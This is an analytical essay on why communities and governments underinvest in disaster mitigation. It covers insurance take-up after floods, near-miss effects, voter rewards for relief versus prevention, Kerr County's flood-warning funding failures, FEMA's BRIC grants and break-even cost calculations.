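The flood itself should have taught people very little. Most communities had decades of flood records and public maps, and the government did not raise premiums after a flood. In a standard model of learning that Gallagher tested, a person who has seen *S* floods in *t* years estimates the annual probability as

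(*S* + *α*) / (*t* + *α* + *β*)

where *α* and *β* represent the person's starting belief. Suppose that belief is 10%, with *α* = 1 and *β* = 9. Someone who knows of five floods in 50 years puts the risk at 10%, and another flood the next year raises the estimate only to 11.5%. Someone who knows about only the last five years, all of them dry, starts at 6.7%, and a flood nearly doubles the estimate to 12.5%. As dry years accumulate and that flood drops out of memory, the estimate sinks again. Gallagher found that the model fitted the rise and fall in insurance poorly if people used the whole record, and much better if they discounted older floods.

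People may forget old floods, or move away and sell to newcomers who never knew about them. Gallagher found that insurance take-up fell back faster in growing communities, which suggests newcomers are part of the reason, but he found no clear difference between counties with high and low migration. Which explanation is right matters because reminding long-standing residents of past floods would do little for a family that arrived last year.

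Television had a similar effect. In communities that did not flood but shared a local TV market with one that did, insurance take-up rose by about a third as much as in the flooded communities. The increase did not depend on how close they were to the flood or whether they had a similar flood history. These viewers were reacting to the news of a flood more than to what it implied about their own risk.

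Gallagher's account of prices makes going without flood insurance look more reasonable than Wagner's does. He reports that the government charged most homeowners 30–40% more than its own estimate of their expected damage, to cover expenses. Wagner studied only high-risk zones and compared premiums with claims, so they may both be right. A homeowner on moderately safe ground could have had good reason to decline insurance, so being uninsured doesn't by itself show that someone misjudged the risk.

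### When near misses reassure

In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people often learn the wrong lesson from a near miss, even though it could warn them with little harm. They told some participants about an earlier escape that was due to luck, then asked all participants to choose flood insurance and decide whether to evacuate before a hurricane. Those told about the escape chose less insurance than the others, sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate.

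People's response to a near miss depends on whether they see it as a disaster they avoided or one that almost happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". If a storm leaves a house untouched, the owner may conclude that the house is safe. If the storm also drops a tree on the neighbour's car, the owner is more likely to think about where the next tree will fall. Dillon believes that near misses change how dangerous an event feels rather than how likely people think it is. If so, repeating the odds to someone who has just had a lucky escape may have little effect, and describing the harm that nearly happened may have more.

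Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found the same pattern in another hurricane experiment. People who heard about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than people who heard about one with visible harm or about none at all. Hearing about a harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, which accounted for at least part of the effect.

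These experiments used imaginary hurricanes, and a real pair of storms gave a different result. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the coast later that year. Dillon cites work by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who looked for a "cry wolf" effect and found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran. People deciding whether to leave home for a few days may rely more on the official warning and forecast than on what happened last time.

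### Stating the odds over a longer period

If people ignore a 1% annual chance of disaster because it falls below their threshold for concern, one remedy is to describe the same risk as a 26% chance over a 30-year mortgage. The expected loss is the same, so a perfectly consistent person would make the same decision either way.

People tend to take a risk more seriously when its odds are quoted over a longer period. In 1978 the psychologist Paul Slovic and two colleagues told one group that a car trip had about a one in 3.5 million chance of ending in a fatal accident, and told another that the chance was about one in 100 over a lifetime of driving. In the first group 10% said they would wear seat belts more often, compared with 39% in the second. That study measured only intentions, but in 2020 Kunreuther and two colleagues reported six experiments in which participants' decisions affected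 their pay. Quoting the odds over a longer period still increased insurance purchases when people chose repeatedly and saw the results.

The method costs almost nothing and gives people a more useful number without exaggeration, but it only works if someone has already calculated the annual probability.

### Do managers and officials make the same mistakes?

A bridge manager gains experience of disasters no faster than a householder does. But an organisation can hire engineers to work out the odds, and the experiments suggest that knowing them should remove much of the tendency to neglect rare events.

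Neglect of rare events explains the inaction of Maryland's bridge authority much better than that of the Fukushima executives, because the executives had an estimate of the wave and the authority never obtained an estimate of its risk. The authority had also experienced a resilient near miss, the kind that can make a structure seem safe, when the bridge's fender stopped a ship in 1980.

Training doesn't seem to remove the near-miss effect. Dillon and colleagues included specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters in their experiments, and Newswise reports that these experts also bought less insurance and were less willing to evacuate after a near miss. AIHA, an association of workplace health and safety professionals, has published the view that safety professionals are "nearly alone" in routinely treating near misses as warnings. The experiments are better evidence than a profession's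 view of itself, but both could be right, since safety officers look for near misses as part of their job and risk analysts may work mostly with models.

Managers also tend to overlook near misses because the project usually succeeded. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations learn from obvious failures but tend to count near misses as successes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a study of insurance for companies developing advanced AI, argues that psychological biases are strongest for catastrophic risks and that they affect firms as well as individuals, especially young firms with overconfident founders. This argument rests mainly on economic theory and past cases, so it gives reason to expect these biases in companies but does not measure how large they are.

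Records from NASA suggest that managers can help their staff recognise near misses instead of treating them as successes. Peter Madsen and his colleagues examined anomalies on the agency's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. Design World reports that NASA was better at recognising near misses in periods when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the projects, though other things may have changed at the same time. Madsen's explanation is that employees are good at working out what their managers really value. If he is right, engineers are more likely to notice a near miss when they think their managers want to hear about it.

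## Do voters reward relief more than mitigation?

Elected officials control much of the money for mitigation, and most of them want to be re-elected. If voters reward them for relief cheques but not for levees, officials have a reason to wait for the flood even when they understand the risk. American election returns suggest that voters do behave this way, although in surveys most Americans say they would rather prevent disasters than pay for relief.

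### What the election returns show

Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared presidential votes with federal disaster spending in about 3,100 US counties over the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They sorted federal programmes into relief and mitigation. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants to families and local governments. Mitigation, which they call preparedness, included flood control, beach protection and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes.

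Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year. The federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on mitigation, or roughly $16 on relief for every $1 on mitigation. Relief spending in the three years before an election rose from $5 per person for the 1988 election to $68 for the 2004 election, while mitigation spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53, excluding fire department grants that mostly concerned terrorism.

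Healy and Malhotra then looked at whether the president's party did better than usual in a county after spending there rose. They allowed for national swings, the county's usual leanings, its previous vote and the damage it had suffered. Where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Mitigation spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

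The gain in votes from relief came from money that went directly to individuals. The table uses Healy and Malhotra's estimates to show how vote share changes when each kind of spending rises from $1 to $10 per person.

| Kind of spending | Change in vote share (points) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Relief paid to individuals | +0.9 | ±0.4 |
| Other relief, such as clearing debris | −0.1 | ±0.5 |
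| Mitigation paid to individuals | −0.2 | ±1.7 |
| Other mitigation, such as flood control | −0.2 | ±0.3 |

Clearing debris seems to have won no more votes than building flood defences, so the apparent preference for relief over mitigation may largely be a preference for cheques over public works. Only 0.4% of mitigation money went to individuals, which is too little to tell whether voters would reward, say, a grant for raising their own house.

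These are correlations, and presidents do not hand out relief at random. A county where the president's party had done one point better at the last election received 1.8% more relief. Healy and Malhotra controlled for the previous vote, but if an administration also campaigned harder in the places it favoured, their estimate would attribute some of the campaign's effect to relief. Relief also does not always help the president's party. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina, but the party lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suspect that voters remembered the bungled initial response better than the money that came later.

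### Where the $15 figure comes from

Healy and Malhotra also produced a widely repeated estimate that $1 of mitigation prevents about $15 of damage. They first compared each county's disaster damage with the federal mitigation money it had received over the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in mitigation spending was associated with 0.105% less damage in the following cycle.

To turn the percentages into dollars, they used national totals. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so 0.105% of it is about $49.4 million. Mitigation over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% of it is $6.7 million. Dividing one by the other gives the damage that each dollar prevents in a single cycle:

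$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

A levee lasts longer than four years, so they added the benefits from all later cycles. They marked these down by 4% a year for interest and 6% a year for wear, which come to about 17% and 26% over four years:

$7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

The estimated return is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.105% runs from about 0.02% to 0.19%, which would put the return anywhere from $3 to $27. Raising the interest rate from 4% to 7% lowers the central figure to about $11. That figure is also an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project would return less if the government funded the most urgent ones first. The $1 counts only federal spending, and states often put in matching money, so the return on total government spending was probably lower.

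The $15 estimate is some evidence that the United States spent too little on mitigation in general, but it is a poor guide to the return on protecting one bridge or nuclear plant from a rare disaster. Almost every county in the data had some damaging event in each cycle, and most of these were presumably ordinary storms and floods. The calculation applies the percentage reduction in a typical county to the national total, which assumes that mitigation reduces damage from a great hurricane in the same proportion as damage from a thunderstorm. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief from the 2035 Initiative, puts expert estimates at $4 to $15, with this one at the top.

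### What people say they want

Healy and Malhotra inferred what voters value from how they voted, whereas Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked people directly in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, explained the difference between prevention and relief, and asked which the government should put first. Prevention was the choice of 69%, and relief of 20%. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. When they repeated the survey in 2023, with the pandemic less on people's minds, support for more spending had fallen slightly, but respondents still strongly preferred prevention.

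They also asked people to judge an imaginary governor running for re-election. In some versions the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, and in others the governor had declined to do so. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

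Survey answers have no direct consequences, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 measures that state legislatures had put on general-election ballots between 1990 and 2022 purely to prepare for natural disasters. Voters passed 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots. With only 11 cases, the difference amounts to about one measure, and some of the votes followed a disaster. California's $4.1 billion flood bond passed with 64% of the vote in 2006, a year after Katrina. Concern about levees soon faded even in New Orleans. Still, these results give little sign that voters are hostile to mitigation.

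Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, are more pessimistic, although their numbers are similar. They asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparation. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is less than half, and describe their subject as mass opposition to long-term investment. But by their own count, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparation between 1985 and 2010. Preparation therefore got about 3%, and 48% looks like strong support by comparison.

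They expected people who had lived through a disaster to want more preparation, but found no sign of it. Respondents who reported the most disruption from disasters over the past ten years gave preparation less than one percentage point more than those who reported the least, a difference that could easily be chance. Official records of damage and injuries in the respondent's county did not predict the answers either. This seems to conflict with Gallagher's finding that floods lead more people to buy insurance. However, that effect shrank year by year, so a question about the past ten years might miss it. A homeowner might also insure their own house after a flood without changing their view of how governments should spend.

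Information had more effect than experience. Bechtel and Mannino told a randomly chosen group that more investment in preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. People who weren't told this allocated an average of $44.4 million to preparation. The group that was told allocated $5.25 million more, a modest increase given the size of the claimed savings.

A second experiment varied the price. Respondents read about a river that floods once every ten years and a dam that would reduce the damage by $20 million. The dam cost $2 million, $8 million or $14 million, again at random. Average support was less than five points higher at the lowest price than at the highest, at about 68 versus 63 on a scale from 10 to 100. The middle price made no clear difference. The effect may have been small because even the $14 million dam would save an average of $2 million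 a year and pay for itself in about seven years. The result is weak support for the claim that people adopt cheaper remedies sooner.

State legislators may misjudge what their voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, ran a survey experiment with legislators and the public, and found that the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. Gilens and colleagues report that after people in this study saw what their state spent and what past disasters had cost, they wanted, on average, about six times as much spending on both. That is strong support for mitigation, but it would leave the balance between mitigation and relief unchanged. The legislators were also open to spending more on preparedness. But they said they gave less weight to attentive voters' wishes about preparedness than about relief, and Gilens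 and colleagues add that they wrongly believed voters cared more about relief.

### Why support does not turn into votes

If most people want mitigation, it is puzzling that presidents gain nothing by paying for it. Voters' short-sightedness explains this poorly. Short-sighted voters should prefer relief when asked, and in these surveys they mostly don't. They should also respond most to money that arrives just before an election, yet Healy and Malhotra found that spending in the final year had about the same effect as spending over three years. Patience matters somewhat, but the most patient people in Bechtel and Mannino's survey gave preparation only about two percentage points more than the least patient, far too little to explain a budget that favours relief by thirty to one.

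It is more likely that voters don't know what officials have done. A family knows when it gets a relief cheque but may never hear that the levee protecting it was strengthened. The imaginary governor did well from prevention in a survey that told every respondent about the spending, but real voters seldom get such a clear account. However, Healy and Malhotra saw no sign that large projects, which should be easier to notice, won more votes than small ones. They had no data on press coverage, though, and even an expensive drainage scheme can go unnoticed.

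Voters might reward mitigation more if it were better publicised, and a federal programme called Project Impact provides tentative evidence of this. In the late 1990s the programme gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each for mitigation and involved local businesses and community leaders in planning it. Between 1996 and 2000, while a Democrat was president, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9% higher in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

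Mitigation budgets could be small because politicians misread voters, but that wouldn't explain why the money governments did spend on mitigation won no votes. Election returns suggest that politicians are right to expect little reward for mitigation, even if they are wrong about what their constituents want. Politicians' low expectations and voters' lack of response probably reinforce each other. Officials who expect no credit for a sea wall have little reason to publicize it, so voters don't hear about it and give them no credit.

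Publicity would not solve everything, because voters who know about a sea wall still can't see the flood damage it prevented. Flood victims also press for help much harder than people who might be flooded one day, and officials may respond to whoever presses hardest, regardless of survey results.

### Governments that prepared anyway

People who have lived through two similar disasters can compare them. If the first cyclone killed thousands and the second killed a few dozen, survivors have some idea of what the government did in between. Bussell (2025) builds on this in *Shocks and Politics*, where she theorizes that rulers prepare when past disasters have affected a large share of the population, an opposition could exploit the next failure, and the state is capable of carrying out the plans.

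Bussell tested the theory on ten African countries, three in South Asia, and the states of India. She scored each against the Hyogo Framework, a set of international standards for reducing disaster risk that governments adopted in 2005. The standards cover measures such as warning systems, building codes, public education and emergency funds. Nearly every country had done something, and only Togo scored low on everything. India and Mozambique scored highest. Mozambique was one of the two poorest countries in the group, so poverty evidently did not prevent good preparation. Bussell found no clear link between the scores and national income, past exposure to disasters or foreign aid when she examined each factor separately, though thirteen countries are too few to rule out a moderate link.

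Her most detailed evidence comes from India. In October 1999 a cyclone killed more than 10,000 people in the eastern state of Odisha. The state's warning and communication systems had failed, and an election was due in February. By the end of the year the government had set up India's first state agency for disaster preparedness. The government lost the election, but its successor kept and expanded the agency. Later cyclones killed far fewer people. Officials said that when another severe cyclone approached in 2013, people in the areas hit in 1999 left readily, days ahead, while some elsewhere had to be forced out.

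Gujarat, in the west, had two disasters under the same ruling party. A cyclone killed about 3,000 people in 1998, and work on a new policy began but gradually stopped. After an earthquake killed about 20,000 in 2001, the government created a disaster agency in less than two weeks. Bussell attributes the difference to elections. The cyclone came just after the party had won a new term, and it struck a region where the party held 83% of the seats. The earthquake came two years before the next election. It hit the same districts and others where the party held only 57% of the seats.

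The national government took longer to act. An expert committee recommended a national disaster management system in 2001, but ministers left the matter to the states. Parliament passed a disaster management law a year after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 16,000 people in India.

Bussell's explanation is plausible, but death tolls explain these four Indian cases just as well. The three disasters that killed 10,000 people or more led to new institutions, and the one that killed 3,000 did not. She infers the politicians' motives mainly from the timing. Under her theory, Tamil Nadu should also have prepared poorly, because it scored low on both past exposure and state capacity, yet it was among the best-prepared Indian states. The measure of exposure may be the reason. For Indian states, Bussell had to count disasters rather than the people they affected, so the 2004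 tsunami counts as a single event.

Elsewhere the pattern is mixed. Kenya had competitive elections and was heavily exposed to drought but prepared little, which Bussell attributes to weak coordination by the state. Ethiopia's rulers faced little opposition but still prepared fairly well. People she and her colleagues interviewed thought the government wanted legitimacy at home and abroad. In Senegal, where past disasters had affected fewer people, the government concentrated on relief and used it politically. Flood aid to the city of Saint-Louis fell in the year after an opposition mayor took office.

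These cases disprove the claim that governments never prepare because voters won't reward it. They are weaker evidence against the claim that societies wait for a disaster before preparing, because Odisha, Gujarat and the national government all acted after one. All three did then prepare for the next disaster, whereas Texas did not after its freezes in 1989 and 2011.

Bussell's theory also works best for hazards that return often. Someone who votes for 40 years has a 92% chance of seeing at least two disasters to compare if the annual probability is 10%, but only a 6% chance if it is 1%. Many of the government measures she studied, such as setting up agencies, issuing warnings and planning evacuations, were also fairly cheap compared with rebuilding a dam or protecting a bridge.

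## Who pays for mitigation, and who benefits?

Even an official who understands a risk and never faces voters may have a good financial reason not to reduce it. The sea wall in the hypothetical port town costs $10 million a year and prevents $20 million a year in expected losses. If the national government would cover 60% of the damage after a surge, the town would bear only $8 million of those losses. The wall is worth building for the country, but it would cost the town $2 million a year more than it saves the town.

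If a town pays a share *c* of the cost of a remedy and receives a share *b* of the benefits, it comes out ahead only when

benefit-cost ratio > *c* ÷ *b*

The wall has a benefit-cost ratio of 2. A town that pays the whole cost and gets 40% of the benefits needs a ratio above 2.5, so it won't build the wall. If a grant covers 75% of the cost, the town needs a ratio above only 0.625. It would then build this wall, but it would also build walls with ratios between 0.625 and 1, which cost the country more than they save. The town's interest matches the country's when its share of the cost, *c*, equals its share of the benefits, *b*, for instance when the government pays for 75% of the mitigation and 75% of the damage.

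### Kerr County

Kerr County, Texas, has about 53,000 residents and many riverside summer camps. In 1987 a flood on the Guadalupe River killed ten teenagers as they left a church camp. A year later the Upper Guadalupe River Authority, a local agency, raised taxes by nearly 50% to pay for a warning system, according to Axios' *Why Kerr County lost bid for flood warning funds*. The system later fell into disrepair.

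Another deadly flood in 2015 revived the subject. In March 2016 Tom Moser, a county commissioner, told his colleagues that theirs was probably one of the most flood-prone areas in Texas and that neighbouring counties had better warning systems. Kerr had flashing lights at river crossings. Some residents objected to sirens because they feared false alarms at night, and Moser told Michigan Public (2025) that the commissioners took sirens out of the plan. The remaining plan, priced at about $1 million, consisted mostly of gauges and sensors that would tell officials when to alert the public.

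The Texas Tribune (2025) read the transcripts and found that the commissioners discussed flood warnings nearly two dozen times after 2016. Local agencies had five chances to get the money.

| Date | Possible source of money | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Federal grant of $731,413 towards a $976,000 system | The state, which distributes these grants, refused because the county had no current hazard mitigation plan |
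| 2017 | $50,000 from Kerrville, the county's largest city | The city council voted 4–0 not to contribute |
| 2018 | Federal grant of about $694,000 towards a $925,000 system | The state refused in a letter of March 2020 |
| 2021 | $10.2 million in federal pandemic aid | The county spent it on other things |
| 2024 | State grant of $50,000 and an interest-free loan of $950,000 | The river authority declined |

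Axios obtained the documents behind the second refusal. The state had received 565 applications for a total of $4.5 billion and had about $1 billion to give out. The money came from a programme that the federal government funds after a disaster, in this case Hurricane Harvey in 2017. Counties in the Harvey disaster area, which did not include Kerr, had priority. The preference is understandable, but it put a county preparing for a future flood behind counties that had just been flooded.

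The pandemic aid was enough to pay for the system ten times. The county spent $7 million of it on radios for the sheriff and fire services, $1 million on stipends and raises for sheriff's employees, and just over $600,000 on new posts. It also built a walking path. In a county survey, 42% of the 180 respondents wanted to reject the money, largely for political reasons. According to the Texas Tribune, the commissioners may not have known they could spend the aid on flood warnings.

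The state's offer in 2024 was worth more than its 5% grant, because the remaining $950,000 was an interest-free loan. Repaying it over 30 years would have cost about $32,000 a year, or 60 cents per resident. At a discount rate of 3%, those payments have a present value of about $620,000, so the state was in effect covering 38% of the cost. The usual federal terms would still have been much more generous, with a local share of about $250,000. Local officials also doubted that they could repay the loan, and the state could penalise them if they failed.

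Before dawn on July 4, 2025, the Guadalupe River rose more than 32 feet. The flood killed at least 108 people in Kerr County, including 28 at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp. The toll for the wider region is 136 in ABC News' *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems* (2026) and 139 in Mallonee's *What another Texas flood revealed about the state's warning system* (2026).

US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that figure, a $1 million warning system is worth its price, excluding upkeep, if it has at least a one-in-ten chance of saving one life before it wears out. That condition was easy to meet in a valley where ten teenagers had died in one flood.

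It is much less certain that the planned system would have prevented most of the deaths in 2025. The National Weather Service issued serious warnings that night. But the three county officials in charge of emergencies were asleep or out of town, and dispatchers held back alerts while they waited for a supervisor's approval (Satija and Grunau, *Kerr County has new flood sirens*, 2026). Gauges would have shown how fast the river was rising, but someone would have had to be awake to read them. Sirens might have done more. They helped evacuate Comfort, a nearby town of 2,000 people that had practised for a flood (MPR News, *A decade of missed opportunities*, 2025).

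That summer the Texas legislature set aside $50 million for sirens and gauges in 30 counties. Local governments in zones the state identifies as prone to flash floods must now install, maintain and test sirens, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Kerr County installs first flash flood warning sirens under Senate Bill 3*. By July 2026 Kerr had six sirens, most near the camps. The river authority spent $1 million from its reserves on them, about as much as it had declined to borrow two years earlier, but this time it expected the state to reimburse it. Officials now estimate that a full system would cost $14 million or more, which suggests that the old plan cost less partly because it would have done so little.

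Storms tested the new equipment in July 2026, flooding some of the same areas. At least two people died. This time sirens sounded and the county sent four alerts to phones, but the system still didn't work for everyone. Mallonee describes a man near Comfort who checked the river authority's new website at midnight, saw nothing alarming and went to bed. A neighbour's phone call woke him four hours later, after the river had risen 25 feet upstream.

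### Who else benefits

Kerr County's taxpayers would have paid for a system that also protected thousands of campers and tourists, most of whose families can't vote there. But this alone doesn't mean that refusing made sense for residents. Even if they received only a tenth of the benefit, the system would be worth its cost to them if the total benefit were more than ten times the cost. It would reach that ratio if it were expected to save a little more than one life. The project would have cost about 1.5% of the county's annual budget. Resistance to taxes and the hope that somebody else would pay seem to explain the refusal better than the presence of visitors does.

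Expected relief can also send the benefits of prevention elsewhere, as with the port town's sea wall. *The Political Economy of "Natural" Disasters* (Cohen and Werker, 2008) models a government that can spend money on preventing disasters or responding to them. When the government expects foreign aid after a disaster, prevention saves it less, so it is more likely to spend too little on prevention. Donors could in theory refuse to help governments that failed to prepare, but governments know that few donors would let flood victims go hungry to enforce such a rule.

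The logic is sound, but the measured effects look modest. Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, found that after federal grants to American households, people bought somewhat smaller flood insurance policies but were about as likely to have one. The share with insurance may have held steady partly because many recipients must buy it as a condition of the grant. Wagner also thought hope of a bailout mattered less than misjudgement of the risk. Expected relief probably matters more for roads and bridges, where the federal share can be very large, as it was in Baltimore. It explains little about Kerr County, because a warning system mainly saves lives, which relief payments cannot replace.

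In the United States so far, a lack of money seems to hold towns back from mitigation more than the prospect of federal relief does. States no longer know how much relief to expect, according to *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* (Brown, 2026). If the prospect of relief had been the main obstacle, towns should now be preparing harder. But *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) describes communities scaling back long-planned projects because the government cancelled their grants. This is a rough test, and a year or so is too short to settle the question, since towns might adapt later.

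Similarly, builders pay to strengthen houses, but the people who live in them benefit. A builder who spends an extra $2,000 tying down a roof gets the money back only if buyers will pay more for the house. Buyers can't see the metal straps above the ceiling, and the builder will have sold the house by the time a hurricane comes. Buyers may pay for protection they can see, since Wagner's records suggest that homeowners knew raised houses were safer. Landlords have less reason to pay for protection when the tenants and their belongings are what's at risk. Building codes address the problem by making every builder pay for the work, so no builder loses business by doing it.

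Regulated electric utilities, by contrast, worry that they will pay for mitigation and not be allowed to pass the cost on to customers. In most American states, a commission sets a utility's prices and lets it recover only the costs the commission accepts as reasonable. If a utility strengthens its lines without approval, its shareholders may bear the cost while its customers benefit. Commissions usually let utilities charge customers for repairs after a storm, which weakens the incentive to prepare much as disaster relief does.

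Florida changed these terms in 2019, after two severe hurricanes. Its utilities must now file long-term plans for protecting the grid from storms, and they can recover approved costs through a separate charge on bills. The charge removes the reason to wait, but it can encourage overspending. Utilities usually earn a profit on capital projects, so they may prefer burying a power line to trimming the trees beside it, even where trimming is better value. Texas power plants sell into a competitive market and have no such guaranteed charge.

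### Getting through the application

When a grant covers 75% of a project's cost, a town can want the project even if it isn't worth the full cost. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the main American programmes, therefore generally requires applicants to supply a benefit-cost analysis. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reported that applicants find this difficult. The requirement is reasonable, but it favours places that already employ engineers and grant writers.

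Kerr lost its first chance because it was missing a plan, then hired a consultant and an engineering firm to help with its second application. Towns with less money often give up earlier. Kilgore, a Texas city of fewer than 14,000 people, wanted $575,000 to map its drainage pipes. Clay Evers, the public works director, had been using maps in a spiral notebook from 1965 as dozens of pipes collapsed under streets and gardens. The state offered a grant for 13% of the cost and asked for a second, lengthy application. Evers withdrew, telling The Texas Tribune and ProPublica that he would have had to hire an expensive consultant to write it.

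In Robinson, another Texas city, officials asked for about $2.4 million to buy and demolish houses in the path of floods. The state offered $236,000 on condition that the city commission an engineering study, which would have used up more than half the grant.

A town also pays for an application whether or not it succeeds. If each application takes $30,000 of a consultant's time and has a one-in-five chance of winning, the town spends an average of $150,000 for each grant it wins. That is a small addition to the price of a $20 million levee, but three-quarters of the price of a $200,000 set of river gauges. Cheap projects can therefore be harder to fund than expensive ones, unless a state bundles them or applies on the towns' behalf.

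### BRIC

FEMA launched the Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) programme in fiscal year 2020. It was the country's largest source of competitive grants for mitigation before a disaster, so in principle it suited places like Kerr that had missed out on post-disaster money. Over its first four rounds, communities asked for $15.7 billion and FEMA had $4.8 billion to offer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026).

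BRIC was slow even before the government tried to end it. By March 2025, FEMA had paid out only $62 million and closed 37 of the 1,245 grants it had awarded. Reviewing an application and awarding the money took a median of seven to nine months. These figures come from a GAO audit summarised in Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026).

On April 4, 2025, FEMA announced that it was ending BRIC and would cancel projects that had not received their money. Maryland alone stood to lose more than $80 million, including money for flood protection in South Baltimore. Twenty states sued in July. FEMA's acting head then told the court that the agency had not ended the programme, "contrary to publicity otherwise". In August the judge barred the government from spending BRIC's money on anything else, and on December 11 he ruled that FEMA had terminated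 the programme unlawfully. His order did not require FEMA to award any particular grant, and FEMA could still replace BRIC with a different programme later.

FEMA promised to comply but gave no timetable, and the states went back to court in February 2026. On March 6 the judge gave the agency 21 days to invite new applications. It did so on March 25, with $1 billion available (Aoun Angueira, 2026, *FEMA complies with court order to resume major disaster preparedness grant program*). FEMA had awarded no BRIC grants in the meantime. As of late March, it had committed about $1 billion of the $4.6 billion meant for projects it had selected since 2020.

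FEMA's new round of grants favours construction projects that are ready to start and states that adopt the latest building codes. FEMA (2026) says it has simplified the scoring and stopped funding projects in phases to distribute money faster. Phased funding had let a community use federal money for design before committing to construction. Ending it probably helps cities with finished engineering plans and hurts towns that need a grant to draw them up.

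Applications closed on July 23, 2026. At the old pace, decisions would come between February and April 2027. In October FEMA (2026) announced $896 million in awards, and most of the projects repaired damage from past disasters. About $90 million went to mitigation through the post-disaster programme that had twice turned Kerr County down, and $2.7 million went to BRIC projects.

### Which cost-sharing rules get more built?

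Judging by what happened in Texas, the size of a grant strongly affects whether local governments accept it. The state fund that made the offer to Kerr County has awarded $670 million to 140 projects since lawmakers created it in 2019. But at least 90 local governments turned down its money, and about $100 million sat unused for years. Leaders of about 30 of these governments told The Texas Tribune and ProPublica that the grants covered too little of the cost, even with interest-free loans for the rest. Many had hoped for closer to FEMA's usual 75%.

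Rose Hill Acres, a town of 300, turned down a state offer to cover 14% of the $12 million it needed for flood protection. It would have had to pay the remaining $10.3 million, or about $34,000 per resident. Kerr's share would have been about $18 per resident. Inability to pay therefore explains Rose Hill Acres's refusal much better than Kerr's.

Kilgore gives a cleaner comparison because the town and the project stayed the same. It turned down a grant for 13% of the cost of its drainage study. About four years later, it accepted a federal grant of $300,000, which covered 52%, and began with the most flood-prone neighbourhoods. But more pipes had broken by then, which also made the study more urgent. Local leaders who refused money have a reason to blame the terms, especially after a disaster. A better test would compare similar towns just above and just below the income levels at which the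 Texas fund gives larger grants.

Larger grants also mean that a fixed budget funds fewer projects. If every project would go ahead regardless of the federal share, $4.8 billion could support $6.4 billion of work at a 75% share and $19.2 billion at 25%. The Texas water board kept its grants small to fund as many projects as possible, but many towns then dropped out. Tom Entsminger, who helped launch the fund, said the board had to set the amounts before it knew who would apply or what their projects would cost, and that there was no "specific logic" behind the amounts.

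Generous grants can also cause delay. Kilgore's council had set aside money on the assumption that the state would be about as generous as FEMA, so a state offer that might otherwise have seemed helpful disappointed them. BRIC's applicants asked for more than three times the money available, so many had a reason to wait for the next round instead of paying for the work themselves. The number of applications doesn't show how many would have gone ahead without a grant.

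A grant that buys equipment may still leave a town to maintain it for decades. Kerr County's first warning system deteriorated after local taxpayers had paid for it. According to the Upper Guadalupe River Authority's *Flood Warning System Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), local agencies were still discussing how to fund maintenance of the new one.

The terms of a grant also affect which remedy a place chooses. Texas now pays for sirens and gauges but has set aside no money for the lights and gates that stop people driving onto flooded bridges. In the summer of 2026, a Kerr County commissioner urged his colleagues to apply for siren money before other counties used it up. Moser, who led the project's advisory team, thought it was a mistake to put up sirens before designing the rest of the system, but said the county would do it because the legislature wanted it.

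## When does mitigation save more than it costs?

Whether a mitigation project is worth its full cost depends on how likely the disaster is, how much damage the project would prevent, how long the project would last and how heavily the analyst discounts the future. A grant can make the project cheap for a town, but it doesn't change this calculation.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a remedy would prevent a loss of *A* whenever a disaster strikes, and the annual probability of the disaster is *p*. In an average year the remedy saves *p* × *A*. Adding up those savings over a life of *T* years, at a discount rate of *r*, gives

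benefit-cost ratio = *p* × *A* × *F* ÷ *C*

where *C* is the cost, including upkeep, and

*F* = (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*T*) ÷ *r*

*F* is the value today of receiving $1 a year for *T* years. The remedy breaks even when the ratio is 1, so the lowest annual probability at which it pays is

break-even probability = *C* ÷ (*A* × *F*)

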